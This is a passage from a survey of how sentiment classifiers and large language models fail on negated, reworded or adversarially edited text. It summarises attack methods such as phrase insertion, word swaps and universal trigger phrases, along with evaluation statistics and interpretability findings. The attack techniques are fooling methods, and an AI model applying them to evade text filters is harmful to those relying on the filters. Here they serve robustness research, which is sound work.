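Adding paraphrases of the training sentences to the training data reduced the share of broken sentences from 41.8% to 31.4%. Accuracy on the ordinary test barely changed, from 83.1% to 83.0%. Iyyer and colleagues used the same templates for training and testing, and warn that the improvement applies only to those templates.

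### Inserting longer phrases

*AdvExpander* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) adds whole phrases to a sentence instead of rearranging it. It uses grammatical rules to find places where the sentence could take an adverb phrase, a prepositional phrase, a clause or an appositive (a noun phrase that renames another, as in "the director, a former actor"). A separate network, trained on a large collection of ordinary text, generates candidate phrases. The attack keeps those that most reduce the classifier's confidence, and tries up to 400 versions of a review. If several succeed, it chooses the most predictable one according to the language model GPT-2, as a rough test of good grammar.

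Shao and colleagues tested it on 1,000 IMDb reviews and compared it with TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with synonyms.

| Classifier | Original accuracy | After AdvExpander | After TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 92.0% | 16.4% | 14.3% |
| Convolutional network | 90.0% | 10.9% | 0.4% |
| Convolutional network with certified protection against word swaps | 79.3% | 6.6% | 10.0% |

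The certified network withstood synonym swaps better than the ordinary convolutional network, but inserted phrases, which its protection didn't cover, hurt it more.

The reviews that fooled BERT grew from an average of 257 words to 291. BERT correctly labelled 87.9% of unedited reviews longer than 291 words, so length alone doesn't explain the failures. The added phrases didn't often change the true label either. The majority verdict of three readers matched the recorded label for 84.5% of the attacked reviews and 88.0% of the originals. BERT's accuracy on attacked reviews was 16.4%, so most of its errors were probably genuine. But Shao and colleagues give no separate results for the four kinds of phrase, so the share of errors due to adverbs is unknown.

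Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) made smaller edits in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*. Their attack, CLARE, can replace a word, insert one, or merge two words into one. At each position, it hides the relevant word or leaves a gap, then uses RoBERTa to generate words to fill it. CLARE discards candidates that fit the context poorly or change the text too much according to an automatic similarity score. From the rest, it keeps the one that lowers the classifier's confidence most. It then applies the most damaging edits first, at most one per position.

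Against BERT, CLARE succeeded on 79.7% of Yelp restaurant reviews while changing 10.3% of the words, and on 97.8% of Treebank sentences while changing 7.5%. When Li and colleagues tested the three edits separately, inserting words worked best, with a success rate of 68.1%. But they tested this on a classifier that sorts news by topic, where the attack tended to insert words into noun phrases, so the result doesn't show how well inserted adverbs work against a sentiment classifier.

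The human check of CLARE's labels also covered only news, but the paper's restaurant review examples suggest that the check matters more for sentiment. In one, CLARE changed a remark that food arrives "fast" to say "awfully fast", which could be casual praise or a hint that something is wrong. In another, the reviewer wrote that having a new server "did not impact our service". CLARE replaced "impact" with "enhance", which turns a reassurance into a mild complaint. This edit passed the similarity filter even though it changes what the writer is denying.

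*BAE* (2020) gives more direct evidence that insertion is risky. Its attack also uses BERT to suggest words, with some versions that only replace words and others that can also insert them. Allowing insertions made the attack stronger, but the resulting sentences were less natural and annotators were less likely to recognise the original sentiment. Some of the extra successes must therefore come from edits that obscured or changed the opinion.

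### Removing nouns, verbs and adjectives

Samadi and Sullivan (2024), in *Evaluating Text Classification Robustness to Part-of-Speech Adversarial Examples*, asked which parts of speech matter most to a convolutional network. They made 100 copies of each of 990 IMDb reviews and deleted ten random words from every copy. The label changed in 12,873 of the 99,000 copies (13%). Of those 12,873 copies, 81.7% had lost at least one noun, 77.5% a verb, 68.8% a pronoun and 68.4% an adjective. Fewer had lost an adverb or any other part of speech.

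These percentages don't show that nouns have more influence, because nouns are common. If 16% of the words in a review are nouns, ten random deletions will include at least one noun about 82% of the time, whether or not the label changes. A fair test would compare successful deletions with unsuccessful ones. Adverbs may have ranked low only because reviews contain fewer of them.

Samadi and Sullivan then left adverbs out of the main attack. They trained a second network to predict which deletions of nouns, verbs and adjectives would fool the classifier, and tested the 100 altered reviews that this network ranked highest.

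| Share of words deleted | IMDb | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 91% | 92% |
| 1% | 54% | 85% | 81% |
| 5% | 73% | 70% | 55% |
| 10% | 62% | 58% | 18% |
| 15% | 61% | 43% | 15% |

The fall from 97% to 54% after deleting 1% of the words applies to reviews that the researchers had selected as most likely to fail, so it doesn't describe a typical review. On IMDb, deleting more words did less damage, which suggests that the choice of words matters more than their number, or that samples of 100 are too small for a stable result. Samadi and Sullivan didn't ask people to label the shortened reviews. Deleting "wonderful" from a short review can remove the only evidence of the writer's opinion, and a classifier that then changes its prediction may be correct.

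### Phrases that work on any review

The attacks described so far make a new edit for each text. A universal trigger is a phrase that an attacker can put in front of any text to change the label a classifier gives it. Wallace and colleagues published a method for finding triggers in 2019, but the triggers it found were often nonsense, such as "zoning tapping fiennes", which a reader or a simple filter would notice.

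Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, looked for more natural trigger phrases. They used a network that generates text and adjusted its input until the phrases it produced caused as many classification errors as possible. They excluded a list of sentiment words so that the phrases wouldn't change the opinion directly.

Putting the trigger "combined energy efficiency" before negative Treebank sentences lowered an LSTM's accuracy on them from 82.57% to 19.96%, and an eight-word trigger lowered it to 8.55%. The fragment "but neither the" lowered accuracy on positive sentences from 89.00% to 43.01%. "Neither" doesn't negate anything in the sentence that follows, so the LSTM seems to associate the negator itself with negative sentiment. The longer triggers, which Song and colleagues developed on the LSTM, also lowered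 BERT's accuracy, by 51 percentage points on negative sentences but only 14 on positive ones.

People judged 44.27% of the texts with these triggers to be natural, compared with 22.84% for the older method and 83.11% for ordinary text.

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to make triggers grammatical by accepting only certain patterns, such as an adverb followed by an adjective and a noun. They also penalised phrases that GPT-2 found improbable. Their best triggers reduced accuracy on positive Treebank sentences from 91% to 4%, and on negative ones from 89% to 12%.

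Unlike Song and colleagues, they allowed sentiment words in their triggers. One trigger against positive reviews is "irredeemably disgusting garbage", and one against negative reviews is "wondrously radiant vitality". A review that opens with the first phrase and continues with praise is contradictory, and many readers would no longer call it positive. Even adding "bad bad bad" lowered accuracy on positive sentences to 38%. The results therefore provide little evidence about over-sensitivity. The work is also less current than its date suggests, because the newest research it cites is from 2021.

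Arockiaraj and colleagues also retrained the classifier on texts with triggers, generating new triggers in each of 100 rounds. Accuracy on attacked negative sentences rose to nearly 49%, from 12% according to the paper's abstract but 3% according to its results table. The training could make the classifier over-stable, because it rewards keeping the label when someone adds strong praise or abuse.

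### Moving an adverb

These experiments provide almost no evidence about moving an adverb. Samanta and Mehta delete and insert adverbs, while AdvExpander, CLARE and the method of Singh and colleagues can insert them. The trigger phrases add words at the front of the text. A program could move an adverb by deleting it in one place and inserting it in another, but none of these studies reports a result for that edit.

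The paraphrase network of Iyyer and colleagues comes closest to moving an adverb automatically. One of its templates puts an adverb phrase at the start of the sentence, but they don't give results for individual templates. In the printed example for this template, the original praises a film whose style makes its characters seem "entirely convincing". The paraphrase adds a new adverb, "so", at the start and drops "entirely", "moody" and "heartbreaking", so it doesn't just move an adverb. If a classifier changes its answer here, the missing praise could explain the change as well as the adverb's position could.

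To get a usable figure, a tester would have to move an existing adverb, leave the other words unchanged and have people label both versions. The test should include moves that preserve the label, such as "really not good" and "not really good", and moves that reverse it, such as "just not acceptable" and "not just acceptable". A classifier that only adds up the weights of single words gives both versions the same score, so it would always pass when the label is preserved and fail when it is reversed.

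## Checking that a reported failure is real

A test records a failure whenever the classifier's answer differs from the expected one. Sometimes the expected answer is wrong, as when an attack changed "a real winner" to "a real whiner" but kept positive as the correct label. Even when the classifier is wrong, the cause may be unrelated to the negation or adverb under study, or the test may be too small to support a general claim.

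### Meaning and the true label

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) checked two attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. They asked people to rate whether the edits preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and set 4 as the minimum for a valid edit. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. In one film review, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". An automatic grammar checker also found that the edits added errors to 38% of the texts.

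Morris and colleagues then gave TextFooler stricter limits. Replacement words had to be closer in meaning to the originals, the whole text had to stay more similar, and the edits could not introduce new errors that the grammar checker detected. The attack's success rate against BERT fell sharply with these limits.

| Reviews | Success rate with the original limits | Success rate with stricter limits | Meaning rating, before and after |
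|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41, 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05, 3.94 |
| Rotten Tomatoes sentences | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37, 4.18 |

The limit on replacement words reduced the success rate more than the grammar check did. On IMDb, removing the limit brought the rate back up to 87.1%, while removing only the grammar check raised it to 15.0%.

BERT may have been wrong in some of the cases that disappeared, because strict limits also exclude some valid edits, and an edit can change the meaning of a review without changing its sentiment. For *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people to label short reviews, some original and some altered by one of nine attacks that had fooled a sentiment classifier. Participants' answers matched the recorded label for 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the altered texts. For TextFooler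 the figure was 85.9%, close to that for the originals, so most of its successes probably exposed classifier errors. For BAE and CLARE it was only 55.4%, little better than guessing.

Many bad edits use a synonym for the wrong sense of a word. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) examined 26,600 replacements made by an attack that takes synonyms from WordNet. Only 20.2% were synonyms in the sense the writer had used, and 75.4% belonged to another sense of the word. The texts were news articles, so the proportions may differ for reviews.

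Changing a single word can make the expected label doubtful. *Adversarial Gain* (Henderson, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) includes a review that calls the film *The Transporter* "as lively and as fun as it is unapologetically dumb". An attack replaced "dumb" with "ineffective", and the classifier switched from positive to negative, with 99% confidence both times. "Unapologetically dumb" can be a compliment to an action film, but "ineffective" is a real fault, so the negative label is defensible.

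To judge such cases automatically, Henderson and colleagues divide the change in the classifier's output by the change in the text's meaning, and treat an unusually high result as a sign of classifier error. Ordinary pairs of sentences averaged 0.85, and the "ineffective" edit scored 4.94, so the method would count it as a classifier error. The method also measured no change in meaning when an attack added "fiorentino brio" to a lukewarm review, although "brio" is praise. Because it makes mistakes like these, it can't replace human readers.

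Automatic filters have a similar problem. In *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024) trained a program to write paraphrases that fool a classifier, and filtered out any that seemed to contradict the original or differ too much from it. In a small human check on financial news, only 59% of the program's successful paraphrases kept the true label, compared with 50% for a rival attack under the same filters. During training on film reviews, the program at one point changed "fails to hit the entertainment bull's-eye" to "hit the entertainment bull's-eye".

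Newer language models are better checkers but still miss errors. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, had a language model add or remove negation in Amazon reviews without changing the opinion, for instance by replacing "doesn't work" with "fails". Two other checks followed:

- Two language models judged 1,427 edits, and both accepted 58% of them. When Klein planted errors in accepted edits, 6% of those with a reversed opinion got past both judges, as did 16% of those that made the opinion stronger or weaker. One judge on its own let through 68% of the changes in strength.
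- Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 each reviewed 25 accepted edits that added a negation, and rejected six or seven of them. Most of these had weakened the opinion, as when "one-of-a-kind" became "not ordinary".

Two judges are therefore much safer than one, but people should still label a random sample of the edits the judges accept and look at some of those they reject. On restaurant reviews that people had already labelled, Klein's judges rejected half of the correct edits, and the half they accepted may not be typical.

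### Tests that expect a neutral answer

One of CheckList's tests negates a neutral statement, as in "This aircraft is not private", and the label should stay neutral. BERT failed 98.4% of these cases and RoBERTa 95.4%. These rates don't by themselves show a weakness in negation, because Ribeiro and colleagues had trained both models only on positive and negative examples. A classifier with only those two labels would fail every case if it were scored on its label alone. Ribeiro and colleagues instead counted an answer as neutral if the probability of "positive" was between one third and two thirds, so a model could pass when its prediction was uncertain.

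Results on neutral sentences without negation show how much of the failure is due to the missing label. The table gives the percentage of cases each system got wrong.

| Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That is a private aircraft." | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |
| "This aircraft is not private." | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 98.4 | 95.4 |

BERT failed almost as often without "not" as with it, so this test provides almost no evidence about how BERT handles negation. The commercial services usually classified the unedited sentences correctly as neutral, so their much higher failure rates on the negated ones point to a problem with negation. A tester should run the unedited sentences first and drop any test whose correct answer the classifier can't give.

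### Finding the cause

Ettinger and colleagues wanted every failure in the 2017 contest to have a clear cause, but a strong opinion word left in the sentence can obscure the cause. Mahler and colleagues changed "The performances are uniformly superb" to "The marketing was uniformly superb" and labelled the result negative, because a critic who praises only the marketing presumably has nothing good to say about the film. All six classifiers got it wrong. They may have missed that implication, but any classifier that reacts strongly to "superb" would give the same answer, whatever the critic was praising.

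A leftover word can also lead a classifier to the correct answer for the wrong reason, as in the contest's "worst movies" pair. Testing four related sentences helps to distinguish the possible explanations. In this invented example, one classifier ignores "n't" and another treats it as a sign of a bad review.

| Sentence | True label | Ignores "n't" | Treats "n't" as negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film impressed me. | positive | positive | positive |
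| The film didn't impress me. | negative | positive | negative |
| The film disappointed me. | negative | negative | negative |
| The film didn't disappoint me. | positive | negative | negative |

The second classifier labels the first three sentences correctly but gets the last one wrong. A tester who used only the first pair would miss this mistake and wrongly conclude that the classifier handles negation.

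Some predictions, especially low-confidence ones, change after almost any edit. Klein therefore compared negation edits with edits that replaced neutral words with synonyms, measuring how far each moved sentiment scores derived from two language models' internal activity. The negation edits typically moved the scores by 7% to 9% of the gap between positive and negative reviews. The synonyms moved them by 3%, so some of the movement after a negation edit may have been unrelated to negation. In CheckList's invariance tests, Ribeiro and colleagues reduce this problem by counting a changed label as a failure only if the probability also moves by more than 0.1.

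### Natural wording

Even if the label is right, a failure on a sentence nobody would write reveals little about ordinary reviews. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that people thought a computer had altered 60.3% of the attacked texts, compared with 21.4% of the originals. Morris and colleagues showed people a mixture of real sentences and sentences altered by TextFooler. Participants told them apart with 69.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy fell to 58.8% when the edits had to meet the stricter limits.

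Morris and colleagues prefer software to people for checking grammar, but later results count against this. Readers in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues thought the attacks had introduced errors in 40.6% of texts, while the grammar checker that Morris and colleagues used found errors in only 17.7%. Chiang and Lee found that this checker misses most wrong verb forms. Grammar is also a poor guide to whether a text seems natural, and clarity is a better one. Readers suspected that a computer was involved in 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they found unclear, but in only 25.5% of those they found very clear.

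How much awkward wording matters depends on what the reported failure is meant to show. Someone trying to get an insult past a filter may not care if it sounds odd, so an awkward sentence can still expose a security problem, but it is weak evidence about how well the classifier will sort hotel reviews.

### Sampling error

A test uses a limited number of sentences, and another set would give a somewhat different score. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval for small tests where each answer is either right or wrong. The usual textbook interval can be too narrow for these tests. If a classifier gets all 20 sentences right, the textbook interval is 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval is 84% to 100%.

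For a share *p* of *n* cases, the formula, which *CogniLoad* (2025) gives in full, is:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√((*p*(1 − *p*) + *z*²/4*n*)/*n*)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

In the 2017 contest, 72 of Ohio State's 99 pairs broke more than half of the classifiers, so *p* = 0.727. With *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval, the formula gives (0.747 ± 0.090)/1.039, or about 63% to 81%.

This interval is meaningful only if the 99 pairs are a random sample of some larger set. They aren't, because the team chose edits it expected to cause trouble. The interval doesn't correct for that choice, so it can't be used to estimate how often the classifiers would fail on ordinary reviews.

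Sentences from the same template cause a different problem, because a classifier tends to get most of them right or most of them wrong. Bowyer and colleagues warn that treating them as independent makes the interval around the failure rate too narrow. Suppose a tester writes ten templates with 100 sentences each, and the classifier fails every sentence from seven of them. Treating the results as 1,000 separate cases gives an interval of 67% to 73%, while treating them as ten cases gives 40% to 89%, which better reflects how much the tester has learned.

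### Comparing two classifiers

Mahler and colleagues ran no significance tests, partly because every classifier had labelled the same sentences, so the results were not independent. Paired tests are designed for this situation. They compare two classifiers using only the items that one labels correctly and the other doesn't.

Suppose that classifier A gets 80 of 100 sentences right and classifier B gets 70. The same ten-point lead can come from very different results:

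| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 68 | 55 |
| Only A right | 12 | 25 |
| Only B right | 2 | 15 |
| Both wrong | 18 | 5 |
| Probability of so uneven a split by chance | 1.3% | 15% |
| 95% interval for A's lead, in points | 2 to 17 | −3 to 22 |

The probabilities come from McNemar's test. If A and B were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, so a split of 12 to 2 would be unusual but 25 to 15 would not. A test treating the scores as separate samples would give about 10% in both cases, missing the strong evidence in the 12-to-2 split. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, calculates the probability exactly when there are fewer than 25 disagreements and approximates it otherwise. The intervals use the Bonett–Price method, which *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends for paired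 right-or-wrong results.

A paired test removes the objection about shared sentences, but it can't make hand-picked sentences representative.

### What the break rate leaves out

A bad classifier can have a low break rate because a pair with two wrong answers doesn't count as broken. The following invented results for 100 label-changing pairs show how far break rate and accuracy can diverge.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B | Always answers "neutral" |
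|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences right | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| Only the original right | 35 | 20 | 0 |
| Only the edited version right | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| Break rate | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Consistency | 60% | 10% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 25% | 0% |

B has a lower break rate than A but is far worse by every other measure. The program that always answers "neutral" has a perfect break rate but is never right. The break rate also includes pairs where the classifier got the original wrong and the edited version right. To measure how often an edit fools a classifier that got the original right, a tester should leave those pairs out. A then fails on 35 of 95 pairs (37%) and B on 20 of 30 (67%).

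### Reporting checklist

A report on a classifier's failures should give:

- the classifier's name and version, the labels it can give, and the treatment of neutral answers
- the source of the sentences, the number of templates, and whether anyone chose or tuned the edits to fool a particular classifier
- the number of people who checked each edited label, how often they agreed, and how many texts the tester discarded
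- separate results for label-changing and label-preserving edits, and for each construction
- all four counts for each set of pairs: both right, only the original right, only the edited version right, and both wrong
- results on unedited sentences and on harmless edits such as neutral synonyms
- an interval for each main score, and a paired test for any claim that one classifier beats another
- for an automatic attack, the permitted edits, the maximum number of attempts per text, and the share of successful attacks in which readers confirmed the expected label

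## How large language models handle negated and reworded text

The newest large language models with known scores on negated sentiment are GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, both from 2025. No comparable scores were found for the stronger models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released during 2026, and older failure rates, such as CheckList's from 2019, can't substitute for them. The closest evidence from 2026 comes from factual questions, ethical dilemmas and translation, where the same model can handle negation almost perfectly in one task and badly in another.

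### Sentiment tests of models from 2025

*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) changes one feature of a sentence at a time and checks whether a model still labels it correctly. GPT-4o edited sentences from the two-label Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The negation test mixes five kinds of edit. For example, "They were afraid of the robots" could become "not afraid", "afraid of none of the robots", "seldom afraid", "fearless" or "not unafraid".

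Four people checked every edited sentence and rejected those that weren't fluent or lacked the intended feature. They then labelled the rest without seeing the original labels, and the researchers dropped any sentence labelled neutral. This left about 100 sentences for each of 17 kinds of edit. Each published negation score corresponds to a whole number of sentences out of 96.

The score is the break rate from the 2017 contest, which is the percentage of pairs in which a model classified exactly one text correctly. The table gives it for six of the eight models. Otmakhova and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the Treebank, while the five language models received only an instruction.

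| Edit | BERT | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | Llama 3.1 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 22.9 | 16.7 | 17.7 | 15.6 | 16.7 | 17.7 |
| Added sentiment words | 19.0 | 14.0 | 15.0 | 16.0 | 11.0 | 10.0 |
| Active to passive | 9.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Casual style | 9.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Synonyms and similar swaps | 6.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
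| Average of all 17 edits | 6.5 | 4.2 | 8.0 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 4.4 |

Rewording a sentence rarely fooled GPT-5 or DeepSeek R1, but negation still fooled them. GPT-5 failed on 16 of the 96 negation pairs and BERT on 22. This difference is too small to show that GPT-5 handles negation better, since the 95% intervals for their failure rates overlap (11% to 25% for GPT-5 and 16% to 32% for BERT). A paired test might settle the question, and Otmakhova and colleagues have published a tool for comparing the models' answers sentence by sentence.

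Some of the 16 breaks may be matters of opinion. The instructions to the human labellers gave "negative" as the right answer for "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie", because the writer denies that the film is "the ultimate" one. Many readers would think the film could still be good, just as they would if it were called "not excellent". The language models saw no labelled examples, so a model could be marked wrong for a reasonable reading of such a sentence. On the other hand, the score doesn't count any pairs that a model got entirely wrong.

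Of the tests here, the one that adds sentiment words comes closest to testing adverbs. One of its edits turns "She turns her down" into "She coldly turns her down". But it also adds adjectives and longer phrases, and there is no separate score for adverbs, so it is still unknown how well these models handle "hardly", "supposedly" or a misplaced "just". Nobody searched for edits that would fool a particular model, as the automatic attacks do, and such a search would probably find more failures.

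*Evaluating Cultural Reasoning and Robustness in LLMs for Spanish Political Discourse* (2026) describes a more informative design for counterfactual revisions, in which models label three groups of posts: those on which the annotators fully agreed, those on which they disagreed, and those rewritten to reverse their sentiment. Scoring each group separately helps show whether a model has trouble with the reversal itself or with posts that people also find hard to label. The design also records whether each rewrite reversed the sentiment and how many words it changed, since larger rewrites give a model more clues.

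Sarcasm can reverse an opinion without any negator, as when someone calls a three-hour delay "wonderful". The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) concludes that making a model larger does not guarantee that it will understand sarcasm, particularly when the meaning depends on culture or context. It also cites a benchmark on which a model detected sarcasm less well when researchers moved it from varieties such as British English to ones such as Indian English. These conclusions predate the models of 2026.

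### What the prompt changes

To see how much the prompt matters, Schmitt, Schwerk and Lempert (2026), in *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models*, compared a plain instruction with three other ways of prompting GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two small models from 2024:

- few-shot prompting, which adds some labelled examples
- chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step before it answers
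- self-consistency, which collects several answers and takes the most common one

The experiments used Treebank sentences, German tweets, product and restaurant reviews, and 3,000 tweets that people had marked as ironic or not. More elaborate prompts generally helped, but the best prompt depended on the model. GPT-4o-mini did best with labelled examples in the prompt. Step-by-step reasoning improved Gemini's irony detection by up to 46%.

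That gain may not carry over to other models. Schmitt and colleagues also describe SarcasmBench, a test of eleven language models in which labelled examples worked better alone than with step-by-step reasoning. None of their own four datasets consists of minimal pairs, so a higher score on them could come from better handling of negation or from something else.

Warning the model doesn't seem to help. Otmakhova and colleagues told GPT-5 that someone had modified the text and named the kind of change. Its break rate on negated sentiment stayed the same, and its average over all 17 edits got worse by 0.2 points.

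A prompt can remove some of the doubt about the correct label by giving the model the same rules as the human labellers, such as how to label faint praise. A tester should settle the prompt's wording before looking at the results, use it for both sentences of every pair, and repeat the test with a few other prompts to see how much the score changes. If the tester chooses the best of ten prompts on one set of pairs, the tester must use different pairs to score it fairly.

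### Answering negated questions

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a task that looks harder. They asked questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any other city is a correct answer to the second question, and a model fails if it repeats "Madrid".

The questions came from six existing benchmarks, two each on facts, logical reasoning and images. A program added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to each question. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, then screened the results and rejected 17%, mostly because "never" had added an unwanted idea of time. The researchers reserved about half of the remaining 105,048 pairs for the final test.

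Yoon and colleagues counted a repeated answer only if the model had got the original question right. They used GPT-5.6 Luna to judge whether two answers meant the same thing. Its verdicts on answers from one of the models, Gemma 3 12B, agreed with human judges' verdicts 96% of the time.

| Model | Original questions answered correctly | Correct answers repeated under negation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6% | 60.9% |
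| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9% | 52.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2% | 47.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 71.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 52.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 39.7% |

Llama and OLMo can't process images, so their figures cover only four of the benchmarks. When a model changed its answer to a negated question, the new answer was nearly always the right kind of thing, such as another city. Models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident in it, and also when it was the answer they usually gave to negated questions.

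These rates are alarming, but some of the repeated answers may come from models treating "not" as a typing error. The questions are strange, and the screening prompt told GPT-5.6 Luna to accept ones that were grammatical but unnatural. Almost nobody asks what is not the capital of Spain, and a person who saw that question in an email might assume it was a typing error and reply "Madrid". A tester could check for this misreading by adding an instruction to take every question literally.

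The rates also vary with the type of question. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its answer in 65% of cases on one reasoning benchmark but only 26% on one image benchmark. Because the rate changes this much between sets of questions, it is a poor predictor of how often the model would mislabel "The food was not good".

### Ethical decisions in four framings

In Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, the models had to choose between two replies, which is closer to sentiment labelling. They audited 23 models on 14 dilemmas, such as whether someone should steal to pay for medical care. Each model read a scenario and a proposed decision, and replied "agree" or "disagree". The decision came in four framings:

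- "should [action]"
- "should not [action]"
- "[goal] even if [action]"
- "not [goal] if [action]"

The researchers asked for 30 independent answers to every version and got 39,975 usable ones. They converted the answers to a common form, so that agreeing that someone should steal and disagreeing that they should not both count as endorsing the theft. A model's fragility on a dilemma is its highest endorsement rate across the four framings minus its lowest. A model scores 0 if it always or never endorses the theft, and 1 if it endorses it every time in one framing and never in another.

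The eight open-source models, all small, averaged 0.81. Commercial models from the United States and from China both averaged 0.36, but individual scores varied widely. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.00, GPT-5.1 scored 0.20 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.71. Elkins and Chun attribute the gap between open-source and commercial models to companies putting more effort into training their commercial models to behave well. They found no significant link between size and fragility, but with so few models they could easily have missed one, so the audit can't cleanly separate the effect of training from the effect of size.

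The open-source models endorsed the action 80% of the time when the prompt used "should not", but this figure looks different when converted back into the models' replies.

| Models | Endorsed under "should" | Endorsed under "should not" | Replied "disagree" to "should" | Replied "disagree" to "should not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source | 29% | 80% | 71% | 80% |
| US commercial | 25% | 40% | 75% | 40% |
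| Chinese commercial | 31% | 27% | 69% | 27% |

The open-source models mostly replied "disagree" whether or not the sentence contained "not". Elkins and Chun suspect that the models react to phrases like "rob the store" and miss the negation. But a model that tends to disagree would produce the same pattern even if it understood every word. Testing the models on proposals that nearly everyone supports would help distinguish these explanations. A model that ignores "not" should agree both that someone should call an ambulance and that they should not, while a model that tends to disagree should reject both statements.

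The commercial models did respond to "not", since they disagreed much less often when it was present. But the task is harder than labelling a review, because replying "disagree" to a "should not" statement amounts to a double negative. The framings can also have different implications. Elkins and Chun note that "should not" implies somebody was considering the action, which might lead a model to reason differently.

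Step-by-step reasoning helped some models here too. Grok 4.1's fragility fell from 0.48 to 0.23 with its reasoning mode on. Other model families improved less, and on some dilemmas reasoning made a model less consistent.

### What happens inside the models

A wrong answer doesn't show whether a model missed the "not" or detected it but made an error later. Two groups tried to determine which by studying openly available models, whose internal activity researchers can record and alter.

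In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six large language models sentences to complete, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". They wrote 162 questions in four formats each and compared the scores each model gave two possible next words, here perhaps "frog" and "mammal". The models gave the right word the higher score in 92% to 97% of the sentences without negation, but in only 45% to 58% of the negated ones.

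Yet adding "not" moved the scores in the right direction at least 95% of the time, which Zhou and colleagues call sensitivity. For example, "frog" might lead "mammal" by 5 points in the plain sentence and by 1 point in the negated one. The model has reacted to the negation, but "frog" still scores higher. The measure is lenient, because a tiny shift counts as much as a large one, but a model that ignored "not" would pass only about half the time.

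To find out which parts of the network are responsible, they used two kinds of intervention:

- **Path patching** swaps some internal activity between two runs. The researchers run the plain sentence and save the output of certain layers. They then run the negated sentence, but paste in the saved output at those layers. If the answer changes from "mammal" to "frog", those layers were carrying information that the model needed to handle "not".
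- **Ablation** switches a part off. Zhou and colleagues restricted chosen attention heads, the units that bring in information from other words, so that they could use only the current word and a marker at the start of the text. If accuracy falls, the heads were useful. If it rises, they were doing harm.

Switching off attention around layer 14 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, made the model much worse at handling negation, while switching it off around layer 17 made it better. Zhou and colleagues conclude that some later heads act as a shortcut, promoting words that usually go with "amphibian" whatever the rest of the sentence means. When they switched off attention from a chosen layer onwards, accuracy on negated sentences rose from 50.5% to 67.8% for Llama and from 45.2% to 65.9% for Mistral 7B. These gains are probably a little overstated, because they reported the best layer for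 each model. The models still got about a third of the sentences wrong, so the shortcut explains only some of the errors.

The useful heads promote words that fit the negated phrase, so "not gas" makes "solid" more likely, and they suppress words related to "gas". Zhou and colleagues found promoted words of this kind in more than 80% of their examples and suppressed ones in more than 30%. They consider promotion the main mechanism.

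Yoon and colleagues studied four of their open models in the same spirit, concentrating on Gemma 3 12B. They averaged the difference that negation makes to the model's internal state at the end of the question. Subtracting this average from a negated question brought back the original answer in up to 48.6% of the cases that the model had previously handled well. They then traced three later effects of this signal:

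1. Some attention heads look less at "Spain", which weakens the recall of "Madrid".
2. Other heads look more at "the capital of", which keeps the answer to a city.
3. Certain neurons promote a favourite answer of that type, such as "Paris".

The model's favourite answer depends mostly on the type of answer and hardly at all on which answer the model needs to avoid. This explains why the model repeats the original answer more often when that answer is the favourite.

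When the model failed, all these mechanisms were still active, but too weak. One head's attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36% to 9% when the model succeeded, but only from 38% to 17% when it repeated itself. Doubling the negation's effect on the selected neurons fixed about 41% of the failures.

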